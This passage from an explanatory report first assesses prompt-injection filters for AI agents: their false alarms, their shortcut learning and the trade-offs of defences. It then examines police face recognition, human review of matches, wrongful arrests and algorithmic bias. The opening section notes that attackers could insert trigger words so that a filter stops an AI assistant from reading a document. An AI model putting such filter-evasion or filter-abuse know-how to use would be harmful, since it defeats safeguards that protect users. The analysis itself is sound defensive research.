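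Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, measured this with NotInject, a set of 339 harmless texts that contain one, two or three words typical of attacks. They tested the same filters on real attacks:

| Filter | False alarms on NotInject | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 0.3% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o, asked to act as a filter | 13.3% | 79.1% |
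| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 77.4% |

PromptGuard caught nearly every attack, but it also flagged nearly every harmless text that contained one of the words. Li and Liu built InjecGuard to avoid this. They trained a filter in the ordinary way, then tested it on every entry in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single word is an attack, so any word it flagged revealed a shortcut. They generated 1,000 harmless texts containing the flagged words, added them to the training data and trained the filter again from scratch. False alarms on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and the share of attacks caught rose slightly. An older method for removing shortcuts reduced false alarms about as much, but the share of attacks caught was 10 percentage points lower.

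Some newer models do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports no false alarms for a model called LLaDA-Guard. Another model, Granite, flagged 1.8% of the texts with one typical word and 10.6% of those with three.

Other recent defences still react strongly to single words. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that inserting one of these words into harmless text raised refusals by 40% to 50%. In a small test in *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), a model trained to resist attacks refused about 70% of harmless samples containing such words. One of the refused samples explained how to ignore spaces when comparing two versions of a file.

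Good results on NotInject may not carry over to other text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen filters on the outputs that AI agents receive from their tools, such as calendar entries and payment confirmations. Liu treated a task as blocked if the filter flagged any harmless output in it. The table shows four of the filters. PIGuard gave the same scores as InjecGuard on every input. AgentDojo and BIPIA are collections of test attacks.

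| Filter | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks blocked | AgentDojo attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 37.7% |

The last two columns use a threshold at which each filter flags 1% of harmless inputs. PIGuard did well on BIPIA because its training data included more than 1,000 BIPIA texts. Yet it gave its highest score to the harmless message "Password updated." Horizon-Labs, which was trained on texts like those that agents receive, had almost no false alarms and did best on both collections of agent tasks. A filter can therefore be accurate on the kind of text it was trained for and poor on other kinds.

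Even low false-alarm rates add up over a long task. If a filter flags 5% of harmless outputs independently, it will block about 40% of harmless tasks with ten outputs.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested whether a different threshold would help. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when a filter catches most attacks and most of its alarms are correct. One filter scored above 0.98 on ordinary test data but flagged about a third of harmless texts about security taken from public sources. None of the three filters they trained themselves had a threshold at which it scored 0.95 or more and flagged at most 10% of these texts. Additional training on harmless texts written to resemble attacks nearly eliminated false alarms on similar texts, but many remained on the public texts.

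A filter can also learn a shortcut based on where a text comes from, as the malware detectors in Arp and colleagues' review did. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports that during additional training, Prompt Guard 2's false alarm rate on harmless Wikipedia text rose from 0% to 47%, while its rate on text from every other source stayed at or below 3%. Its overall F1 improved slightly between the first round of training and the last, so a developer who looked only at that score would have chosen the version with the shortcut.

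Attackers can exploit false alarms too. If a single word makes a filter block a document, anyone who can add text to the document may be able to keep an AI assistant from reading it.

### Whether real attackers need such methods

Many security practitioners regard adversarial examples as a minor threat. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers mostly use simple tactics and guesswork, because these take less effort than calculating the best change to an input. A recognition model is also only one part of a larger system. Apruzzese and colleagues contrast Facebook's complex system with research on spam, which often assumes a single classifier whose decision the spammer can see immediately. The head of AI at the security company Sophos asked why anyone should prioritize adversarial examples when many attacks that are more common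 already evade detection.

In slides on this work, Apruzzese reported finding no real incident involving adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about systems that detect intrusions into computer networks. Outsiders can't normally see inside these systems or test inputs on them, and most defences use a lot of resources for little benefit. However, the paper relies on earlier work by Apruzzese for the lack of real cases, so it adds little new evidence about what attackers do now. An incident database also can't include successful attacks that nobody noticed.

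The practitioners' argument is a strong reason not to spend heavily on protection from invisible changes to images, but a much weaker reason to ignore repeated errors, because attackers can also find those by guessing. An attacker who notices that everyone in a vest gets through the gate can exploit that error without any mathematics. Evtimov and colleagues similarly judged that simple attacks are more likely than sophisticated ones and just as hard to defend against.

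The Gmail case also shows when the sophisticated method may be the easier one. The model that sorted attachments was publicly available, so an attacker could study it in private, and misleading it was easier than hiding malware from a specialised scanner. Operators should therefore ask which part of their system is easiest to defeat.

### What each defence costs and leaves open

Adversarial training adds deliberately altered inputs, with correct labels, to the training data. It aims to reduce the worst-case error instead of the average. When Nasr and colleagues tried it on the attachment model, accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97%, tripling the number of errors. Training against larger changes reduced accuracy to below 90%. Attackers who went beyond the changes used in training still succeeded nearly every time. Developers must also anticipate the kind of change, because training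 on slightly altered pixels would not prepare the port's camera for outsiders in vests.

Adding a check that uses a second kind of evidence means an attacker must defeat two different checks, and it can help even if nobody has identified the first system's shortcut. The main drawback is more false alarms. *WAInjectBench* (2025) found that a combination of prompt-injection filters caught many more attacks of some kinds than the best single filter. But the filters tended to flag different harmless texts, so the combined false-alarm rate was nearly the sum of the individual rates. Filters that read the same text may also miss the same attacks, which makes combining them a weaker safeguard than using a badge reader with a camera.

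Limits on repeated attempts are easy to apply and work best when attacks rarely succeed. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew the system thoroughly, and suggested cutting off anyone who sends several suspicious inputs. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) analyses a public challenge in which participants attacked an email assistant. Only 0.8% of attempts in the first phase and 0.3% in the second fully succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 1.5% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and about a 95% chance in 1,000.

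Limiting attempts per account does little against an attacker who has many accounts or can practise on a similar model elsewhere. Once an attacker knows an error that repeats, one attempt is enough. Strict limits can also lock out legitimate users whom the system repeatedly fails to recognise.

Logging and fast updates reduce how long an attacker can reuse an error they have found. If an attack works 50 times a day, it will succeed 100 times if the weakness is fixed in two days and 1,500 times if the fix takes a month. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that attacks are especially impractical against systems whose models keep changing, since an altered input that fooled yesterday's model may fail today.

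This defence requires staff to investigate incidents and means storing data that may be sensitive, such as faces. Each update may also introduce new errors. The defence cannot prevent the first successful attack, which may go unnoticed because a missed input raises no alarm.

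## Whether human review catches a wrong match

Police forces and face recognition companies often respond to worries about wrong matches by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. A human reviewer, like a second model, helps only when they are right and the software is wrong. The reviewer may also know things the picture doesn't show, such as where the suspect was that day.

### The case for human review

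A British government guide, *Police use of facial recognition*, describes a computer that "suggests possible matches". In retrospective facial recognition, police search stored pictures with an image from a past crime. An operator looks through the most similar faces and passes any match to the investigating officers, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST). The officers are then supposed to look for other evidence. A government statement in Parallel Parliament's *Police* calls a match "only ever one piece of intelligence" in a wider investigation.

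One view is that most harm comes from people who skip a step in checking a match or do it badly. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) describes two British cases in which Facewatch, which supplies face recognition to shops, blamed human error. In one, at a Sainsbury's in south London, the system gave an alert about one man and staff approached another, Warren Rajah. A staff member looked back and forth between a phone and Rajah's face, then nodded to colleagues, and they made Rajah leave. If the companies' account is right, the people checking the alert made an error that the software had not.

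In the other case, at a B&M shop in Cardiff in April 2025, staff told Byron Long that he had stolen £75 worth of goods on an earlier visit. CCTV of that visit cleared him by showing that he had bought one packet of cat treats and paid for it. The accusation was false whether or not the system had recognised the right face. A careful comparison of Long with the watchlist picture might only have confirmed the match.

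### Why the comparison is hard

Critics reply that even a conscientious reviewer may fail. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the software is often more accurate than people and makes its errors on difficult cases, so people may be unable to correct them. The search also makes review harder because it picks the most similar faces out of millions. When the culprit is not in the database, the top candidate is an innocent person who looks unusually like him.

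Suppose 1,000 searches each produce one candidate, half of the candidates are the right person, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the right ones. If the wrong candidates were ordinary strangers, the reviewer might accept only 10% of them, passing on 450 right names and 50 wrong ones. If they are lookalikes and the reviewer accepts 40% of them, the number of wrong names rises to 200, and 31% of the people referred to detectives are innocent. The reviewer's score on ordinary pairs of photographs would not reveal this higher error rate.

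The reviewer also has a reason to accept the match, because the computer has already picked this face out of millions. A reviewer who takes that as strong evidence may look for similarities and dismiss differences as due to age or lighting.

Some critics would oppose police use of face recognition even if human reviewers caught wrong matches reliably. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, holds that the technology is too dangerous in police hands whether or not it is fully accurate (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*). Its argument concerns surveillance and police power, so no finding about how well reviewers perform could settle it.

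### Experiments on people matching faces

The experiment closest to police practice used passport photographs. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave people lists of candidates that an algorithm had selected from a large database, and asked them to find the person shown in a given picture. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces and more than 60% of the children's. Passport officers who used such a system daily at work did no better than students. Highly trained facial examiners did 20 percentage points better, so training and selection can help, although practice alone apparently did not.

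Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) compared the accuracy of people and software in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*. The 184 participants rated how likely it was that each of 20 difficult pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each participant's score was the chance that they rated a pair showing one person higher than a pair showing two. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

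| Who rated the pairs | Number of people | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers, who make faster comparisons at work | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers, people with unusual natural ability | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |
| Best algorithm, from 2017 | – | 0.96 |
| One facial examiner averaged with the best algorithm | – | 1.00 |

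The last row is the best evidence for combining people with software. An examiner and the algorithm together did better than either alone, and better than two examiners together. This suggests that people and algorithms made mistakes on different pairs, as Geirhos and colleagues found for pictures of objects. Algorithms have improved so much since 2017 that a person's rating may add less today.

However, the examiners in that study did not see the algorithm's answer. They gave their own ratings, which the researchers later averaged with the algorithm's. A police operator, by contrast, starts from a list the software has made.

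In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate the similarity of pairs of faces, and told some of them that a computer or another person had already judged the pair to be the same person or different people. These labels moved the ratings by a full step on the scale. The effect was the same whether volunteers were told the label came from a person or a computer, although they trusted people's judgement less.

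The volunteers could still tell matching from non-matching pairs as well as before, but the label changed how much similarity they required to call a pair a match. Moving this threshold can produce many more false matches, as in the earlier example with two bell curves.

*Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2023) reports five experiments in which participants saw the decision of a simulated system that was right more than 90% of the time, then decided for themselves whether two faces matched. The help made them more accurate, but they were still less accurate than the system alone, because they overruled many of its correct decisions and left many of its errors uncorrected. In one version, the system was wrong only on pairs that people working alone got right more than 89% of the time, yet participants often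 failed to correct it. The difficulty of the faces cannot explain this, so the system's suggestion must have influenced them.

In a follow-up by Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams performing one-to-one face matching tasks*, 160 participants matched faces with help from a system that was right 95% of the time. Most people again improved with its help, but the average score was below the 95% they could have reached by copying every answer. A few participants got every pair right, so some people can use such a system well, and an employer could test for this before choosing reviewers.

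In these last experiments, people judged one pair at a time, and most were not professional examiners. A trained operator might resist a wrong suggestion better. But the pairs were not lookalikes selected from a database of millions, so the experiments may understate the difficulty of a police search.

### Wrongful arrests in the United States

The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States by March 2026. In June, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reported more than a dozen. New cases or different criteria might explain the difference. Both figures are minimums, because a suspect may never learn that a face search led the police to them.

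Police use the technology far more often than these numbers might suggest. New York's police alone made 2,878 arrests using face recognition in their first five years with it, according to the Federation. Nobody can calculate an error rate from these figures, because nobody has checked how many of the 2,878 arrests were of the right person.

Face recognition linked Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, to a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Police arrested her, and she spent nearly six months in jail. She could not pay her bills from there and lost her home. Because the fraud took place in another state, an obvious check before the arrest would have been to find out where she was at the time.

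Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had allegedly tried to lure a child away from a McDonald's in 2023. Software matched an image of the suspect to a photograph of a man named Dillon. When police arrested him, Dillon said he had been more than 300 miles away. According to CBS News, the match was the key evidence police used against this alibi.

That reverses how the check should work. An alibi can test a match because it does not depend on what anyone looks like, but police lose that test if they treat the match as a reason to disbelieve the alibi. Dillon was later cleared and became a plaintiff in a lawsuit that the American Civil Liberties Union filed in June 2026. In *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, McConvey (2026) writes that the fault in the Jacksonville cases was treating search candidates as probable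 cause, the legal standard for an arrest, when they were only leads to investigate.

Police have sometimes made arrests when the image itself should have stopped them. They identified Christopher Gatlin from a grainy picture of a hooded, partly covered face, and arrested him for assault without corroborating evidence. He spent 17 months in jail. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when she was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the surveillance footage showed a suspect who was not pregnant, a difference anyone could see without skill at matching faces.

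These cases support the police argument that skipped checks cause much of the harm. In each one, detectives had access to facts that cast doubt on the match. But such cases are also the most likely to become known. A wrongly matched person can probably prove the error more easily if they were 300 miles away than if they were at home alone, a mile from the crime. The list of known wrongful arrests therefore probably leaves out people whom the skipped checks would not have helped, and is a poor guide to how many there are.

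### The Kentucky ruling

Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit has brought this question before a federal court. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He then sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

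According to Osorio's complaint, the department's policy allows officers to use a face recognition match only as a lead, not to establish who a suspect is. If so, the department already had the rule that supporters of human review recommend, and the rule did not prevent the arrest.

On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit, writing that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. The judge also refused, at this stage, to give Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they have violated clearly established law.

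Kilmer denies doing anything wrong, and the ruling does not decide whether that is true. When a defendant asks a court to dismiss a case this early, the judge generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would justify a claim. Osorio still has to prove those facts. The ruling comes from one trial court, so it does not bind other courts, though lawyers elsewhere can cite it.

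Judge Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that no court would have issued the arrest warrant if the detective had given "a full picture" of how he arrived at Osorio's name. A judge who signs a warrant is another human reviewer, but can check only what the detective discloses. If the application says that police have identified the suspect, but omits that his name came from a computer and nobody investigated further, the judge's approval adds no new evidence.

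### What British inspectors found

On 11 November 2026, Britain's police inspectorate, HMICFRS, published a report on the use of retrospective facial recognition by police forces and the National Crime Agency. The government had asked for the inspection after tests found bias in the algorithm that police use. Police made 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an account of the findings by the face recognition vendor CaraComp.

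That is about 215,600 searches a year that returned a face for someone to check. The 74% does not measure how often the right person was among the faces. If operators and investigators together accepted a wrong match in one of every 1,000 of these searches, they would wrongly suspect about 216 people a year.

Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on Guardian reporting, quotes the inspectors' finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence" or that they had to make further enquiries before acting. Others knew but did not always make enough enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action.

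The government's argument depends on this second stage of review, so the findings weaken it considerably, though they don't show that review fails everywhere. The phrase "a small number of cases" suggests that the most serious fault was uncommon in what the inspectors saw. But CaraComp reports that police did not always record their use of the technology, and an inspector cannot easily find a mistake in a search that left no record. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch warned that people could become suspects without knowing why.

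The inspectors also found that some users had submitted blurred pictures or pictures with several faces. Rejecting these before the search would be a useful human check, and easier than judging the results, because the reviewer would not have to decide whether two faces belong to the same person.

Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that in 2025 HMICFRS urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective searches and not to close any investigation without one. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for Britain's police chiefs, said the inspectorate's new report recognised the technology's "exciting possibilities". The earlier advice is compatible with the new report, but following it means more searches, and each additional match needs an investigator who knows what to do with it.

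### Which checks add independent evidence

A check is independent of the software to the extent that its result, for an innocent person, does not depend on how much that person looks like the suspect. The invented example of 1,000 searches shows the difference this makes. The first reviewer passed on 450 right names and 200 wrong ones. The table shows what three further checks would leave, assuming that the location check clears four out of five innocent people and never clears a guilty one:

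| Further check | Right names left | Wrong names left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reviewer who judges every pair as the first did | 450 | 200 | 31% |
| Second reviewer, equally good, whose errors are independent | 405 | 80 | 16% |
| Location check | 450 | 40 | 8% |

Two real reviewers would fall somewhere between the first two rows. They see the same pictures, and neither can find a difference that the image is too poor to show. CaraComp recommends asking whether a second trained person agrees with the match. This is worth doing if the second person does not know the first one's answer. Otherwise, the experiments by Howard and colleagues suggest that the second opinion will lean towards the first.

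Hiding the software's ranking and score should make the reviewer less likely to accept a match just because the software suggested it. An operator could also mix the candidate with similar faces from other sources, so that the reviewer can't tell which one the search preferred. But the comparison would still be hard, because a wrong candidate would still look like the person being searched for.

Eyewitnesses are a less independent check on a match than they seem. If a search has found someone who looks very like the culprit, a witness who saw the culprit may well pick that person out because of the same resemblance. The Federation of American Scientists reports that officers have sometimes made this worse with suggestive remarks that led witnesses to confirm the software's result.

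Location records, purchases, work shifts and other people's accounts of the day are much better evidence. But phones can be left at home, friends can lie, and many innocent people have no record of an ordinary evening. A missing alibi is therefore not a reason to believe the match. Police can also look for independent evidence of guilt, such as stolen goods or a payment into the suspect's account.

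Officers at a live deployment can check a match more simply, because the person is in front of them and can often show who they are. The Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts in 2024–25, described earlier, led to conversations of a few minutes at most. Western Australia's police ran a five-month live trial that scanned 1.38 million faces and led to 122 arrests, according to Bot Mutiny. A person reviewed every alert, as CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026) describes, and nine were wrong.

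Even a good human check corrects only one alert, and the same person may set off another the next day. The person harmed by the error can also be left to correct it. Rajah had to send Facewatch his passport and a photograph of his face to confirm that he was not on its list.

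## How much repeated error is acceptable, and who decides

The number of innocent people a reviewer has to clear depends on where someone sets the match threshold. In autumn 2024, British police chiefs raised the threshold for face searches of the Police National Database because the software produced far more wrong matches for some groups than for others. They reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that searches were producing fewer leads.

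### The test of the database's algorithm

The database uses Cognitec's algorithm. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the algorithm for the Home Office, which is responsible for policing. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, which used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The gallery contained about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men.

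The testers ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose picture was in the gallery and 3,914 for volunteers whose picture they had left out. With no threshold, the right person came first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. Since such a search also returns somebody when the right person is absent, the testers measured both kinds of error at several thresholds:

| Threshold | Searches for an absent person that returned someone (FPIR) | Searches that found a person in the gallery |
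|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 91.9% |

At 0.80, the FPIR was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The next table shows how many of 10,000 searches for absent people would return at least one wrong person at these rates:

| Person in the search picture | All | Women | Men |
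|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Asian | 400 | 300 | 530 |
| Black | 550 | 990 | 40 |

The rate for Black women was almost 100 times the rate for white women. That ratio is imprecise because the white rate is as large as its standard error, which suggests that a single volunteer accounts for it. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 reduces the ratio to 12 but widens the absolute gap from 980 searches in 10,000 to 3,530. At 0.70, the ratio is about five and the gap is 5,670.

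The same people also seem to have got wrong matches repeatedly. If the roughly 590 searches for absent Black women had been independent, their 9.9% wrong-match rate would have had a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. The National Physical Laboratory gives 2.6 points, as we would expect if some women got several wrong matches and many got none.

### Why police searches may differ

Police search a database of more than 19 million custody photographs, about 100 times as many as the test gallery. If all comparisons were independent, an FPIR of 2.7% would rise to more than 90%. The lookalikes described earlier would make the real increase smaller.

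The test also used generally sharp photographs of volunteers, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, while police often search with frames from security cameras. Poor images can lower the scores of correct matches, so a strict threshold may reject more correct matches in police searches than it did in the test.

The mix of people in the search pictures also matters, because a wrong match harms the person in the gallery, who usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the search picture. The National Physical Laboratory calculated who the top wrong candidates would be if the search pictures had the same demographic mix as police arrests. Black women would appear in 1% of the search pictures but make up 9% of the wrong candidates at a threshold of 0.70, while White men would appear in 69% and make up 29%.

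### The threshold goes up and comes down

The Home Office had known since 2022, from its own tests, that false positives were more common for women than for men and that performance varied across racial groups. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey used internal documents to reconstruct what followed. Police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024, and the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. The council reversed the decision the next month.

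The public learned of the bias in December 2025, when the Home Office published the test results. The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell journalists what threshold was in use.

In every 10,000 searches, the stricter setting reduced the number that gave police a lead from 5,600 to 1,400. How serious that loss was depends on how many of the lost leads were right. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost about 7% of the right matches. If police searches had behaved the same way, at most about 1,500 of the original 5,600 leads could have been right, and at least 4,100 would have been wrong. The stricter setting may have lost many more right matches when the pictures were poor. Police could have found out by checking a sample of the lost leads against how the cases ended, but Wilding and Boffey's published figures don't distinguish right leads from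 wrong ones.

The police council accepts in its documents that the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias. It also records a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness" and complaints from forces that a once effective tactic now brought little benefit. Their concern is reasonable, since a missed match can leave a violent offender unidentified. The Home Office added that trained officers review every result before anyone acts on it.

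Pete Fussey, who independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases" and called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The Home Office's reliance on review is also less reassuring because police inspectors found that some investigators did not know a match was only intelligence.

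By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database. That is weak evidence that none happened, for the reasons given in the section on human review. A few months later, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, by Wilding and Booth, described one case involving retrospective software, though not necessarily this database. Police arrested a man for a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he had never visited, after the software confused him with another person of South Asian heritage.

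### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test of it with the same volunteers and nearly the same gallery. Every correct match scored at least 3,981 and every incorrect match at most 3,051, so any threshold between these values produced no errors for any group.

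Differences appeared when the testers set the threshold too low, but they were much smaller than Cognitec's. This table compares the two algorithms at settings with similar overall FPIRs:

| Person in the search picture | Cognitec at 0.80 | Idemia at 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| White | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Black | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |

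Most of Cognitec's wrong matches could therefore have been avoided with the same photographs, which is strong evidence that they were not an inevitable result of similarity between faces.

But a system that makes no errors in a test may still make them in use. If none of 401 people gets a wrong match, up to about 0.7% of the population could still be prone to one. The volunteers included a pair of identical twins who scored as high against each other as correct matches did, and the testers left these comparisons out of the false-match results. A search for one twin when only the other is in the gallery would probably return the wrong twin. A gallery of 19 million will contain many more lookalikes than the test did, and the gap between the scores of correct and wrong matches may close.

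*Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, a Home Office statement of 4 November 2026, describes the new algorithm as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". The ministry expects forces to be able to adopt it from 2027, more than two years after police chiefs learned about the old algorithm's errors.

### Essex Police and the Corsight cameras

Essex Police use a different product, from the Israeli company Corsight, to compare passers-by with a watchlist of about 2,000 people. Jennings (2026) reports in *Equality impact assessment* that the cameras scanned about 2.6 million faces before the force paused their use in August 2025. They gave 350 true alerts and four false ones, and police made 120 arrests.

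Experts criticised Essex Police's first impact assessment for relying on tests of other forces' algorithms, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. The assessment also used another product's threshold of 0.6. Scores from different algorithms have no common scale, so a threshold that is safe for one product may not be safe for another.

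Three of the four false alerts came within nine days in August 2025. One involved a tiny, low-quality watchlist picture. Another scored 55.19, just above the threshold of 55. The third involved a side view of a missing child and scored 75.46, so a modest increase in the threshold would not have prevented it. Corsight and the force responded by raising the minimum face sizes for both watchlist pictures and camera images.

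Jennings writes that the force paused deployments on 26 August to analyse these alerts. But Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) attributes the pause to a University of Cambridge study, in which 188 actors walked past working cameras in Chelmsford in February 2025. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the system identified only 50.7% of those on the watchlist at the operating threshold of 55. The rate of correct identification was about ten percentage points higher for Black people than for white people.

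This inequality affects people the police want to find. Matt Bland, one of the researchers, explained that an offender walking past the cameras was more likely to be caught if Black. During the study, the system also misidentified six people, four of them Black, although only a quarter of the actors were Black. Chance alone would produce four or more out of six about once in 27 times, and the researchers considered it an unlikely explanation. Essex Police nevertheless wrote that neither study had found evidence of disproportionate false identification.

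In the second study, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the system found a higher share of watchlisted people, 89%, at the same threshold. If this rate applied in Essex, the 350 true alerts would imply about 40 misses, compared with about 340 at the Cambridge rate.

Different conditions may explain the gap. The laboratory used video filmed in London and Cardiff on bright summer days in 2022, told its volunteers not to look down at their phones, and took their watchlist photographs the same day. Even then, the share of volunteers found ranged from 84% to 93% between deployments. ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) record that the committee advising Essex Police told the force not to ignore either study and to ask the two research teams together why their results differed.

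After a false alert in Southend in October 2024, the force's staff reran the day's video with the threshold at 40 instead of 55. The five original alerts, one of them false, appeared again, along with four new ones that seemed to be correct. The live system had therefore probably found four wanted people and missed at least four. Any force that keeps its video long enough could estimate its misses this way.

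Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, advised Essex not to set the threshold above 55, because the system would then miss more offenders, or below 50 without an exceptional need. Lowering it to 51 would find another 1.7% of wanted people but raise the false-alert rate by 0.23 percentage points with the laboratory's watchlist of 180,000. With a list of 2,000, the increase would be about 26 false alerts per million faces. Taylor thought the gain was not necessarily worth the extra false alerts, but testing cannot settle that judgement, because it depends on how to weigh a missed suspect against a wrongly stopped passer-by.

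Essex Police resumed deployments in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports a company's announcement that there were no false matches in 353,000 faces. This is good news but weak evidence of improvement, because at the force's earlier false-match rate there was a 58% chance of seeing none in that many faces.

### What "no significant difference" means

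The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups in Corsight's false alerts at threshold 55. Researchers usually call a difference significant if groups with equal true rates would show one at least as large by chance in fewer than 5% of tests. A test with few people or few errors can easily miss a real difference.

At threshold 55, the 401 volunteers walked past the cameras nearly 4,000 times and set off seven false alerts. An Asian man, a Black man and a Black woman set off all seven. Three people picked at random from the Asian, Black and white volunteers would all be Asian or Black about 17% of the time, so the result is not statistically significant evidence that the system treats these groups differently. With ten times as many volunteers and the same pattern, 30 people would set off false alerts and all would be Asian or Black, which would happen by chance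 about once in 50 million times.

The threshold setting also matters. With the same algorithm and volunteers, ten people set off 21 false alerts at threshold 50, and the difference between groups became significant.

The choice of comparison also affects whether a difference counts as significant. At threshold 55, the system found 94% of watchlisted Black men and 86% of white men. The laboratory compared all six groups of women and men at once and found no significant difference (p = 0.15). But comparing only these two groups, using the laboratory's published averages and standard errors, gives a p-value of about 0.002, or about 0.04 after correcting for the 15 possible pairs.

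In the Cognitec and Idemia tests, the laboratory would call a system "equitable" if the differences between groups were not statistically significant, even if they were large. Under this rule, a supplier could improve its chances of passing by testing fewer people. A better rule would require evidence that the difference is small, for example that the highest group rate is below a stated limit even at the top of its margin of error.

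The College of Policing suggests a limit for live systems of one false alert per 1,000 faces. With the threshold at 50, the estimated rate for Black women is 2.7 per 1,000 with a watchlist of 18,000 people and 0.27 with one of 1,800. The National Physical Laboratory therefore judged the system inequitable with the longer list and equitable with the shorter one, although Black women's share of the false alerts would be the same with both lists.

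A limit on the average false-alert rate also does little to protect any one person from repeated false alerts. The published rates imply that the Black woman in the test set off five of the seven alerts, in about ten walks past the cameras. A watchlist one-tenth as long would reduce the average rate to a tenth, because her lookalike would probably not be on it. But if the lookalike were on it, she could still expect an alert on half her walks. A limit on repeated alerts would protect her better, though the police would have to record false alerts to enforce it.

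### British and European rules

In its November statement, the Home Office promised a new law under which police may use face recognition only when this is proportionate and based on intelligence. Suppliers or forces will have to get the technology independently tested for bias by age, sex and race. A new regulator will be able to seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules, and the police and businesses will have separate legal codes of practice. *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (Home Office, 2026) extends the plan to other public bodies.

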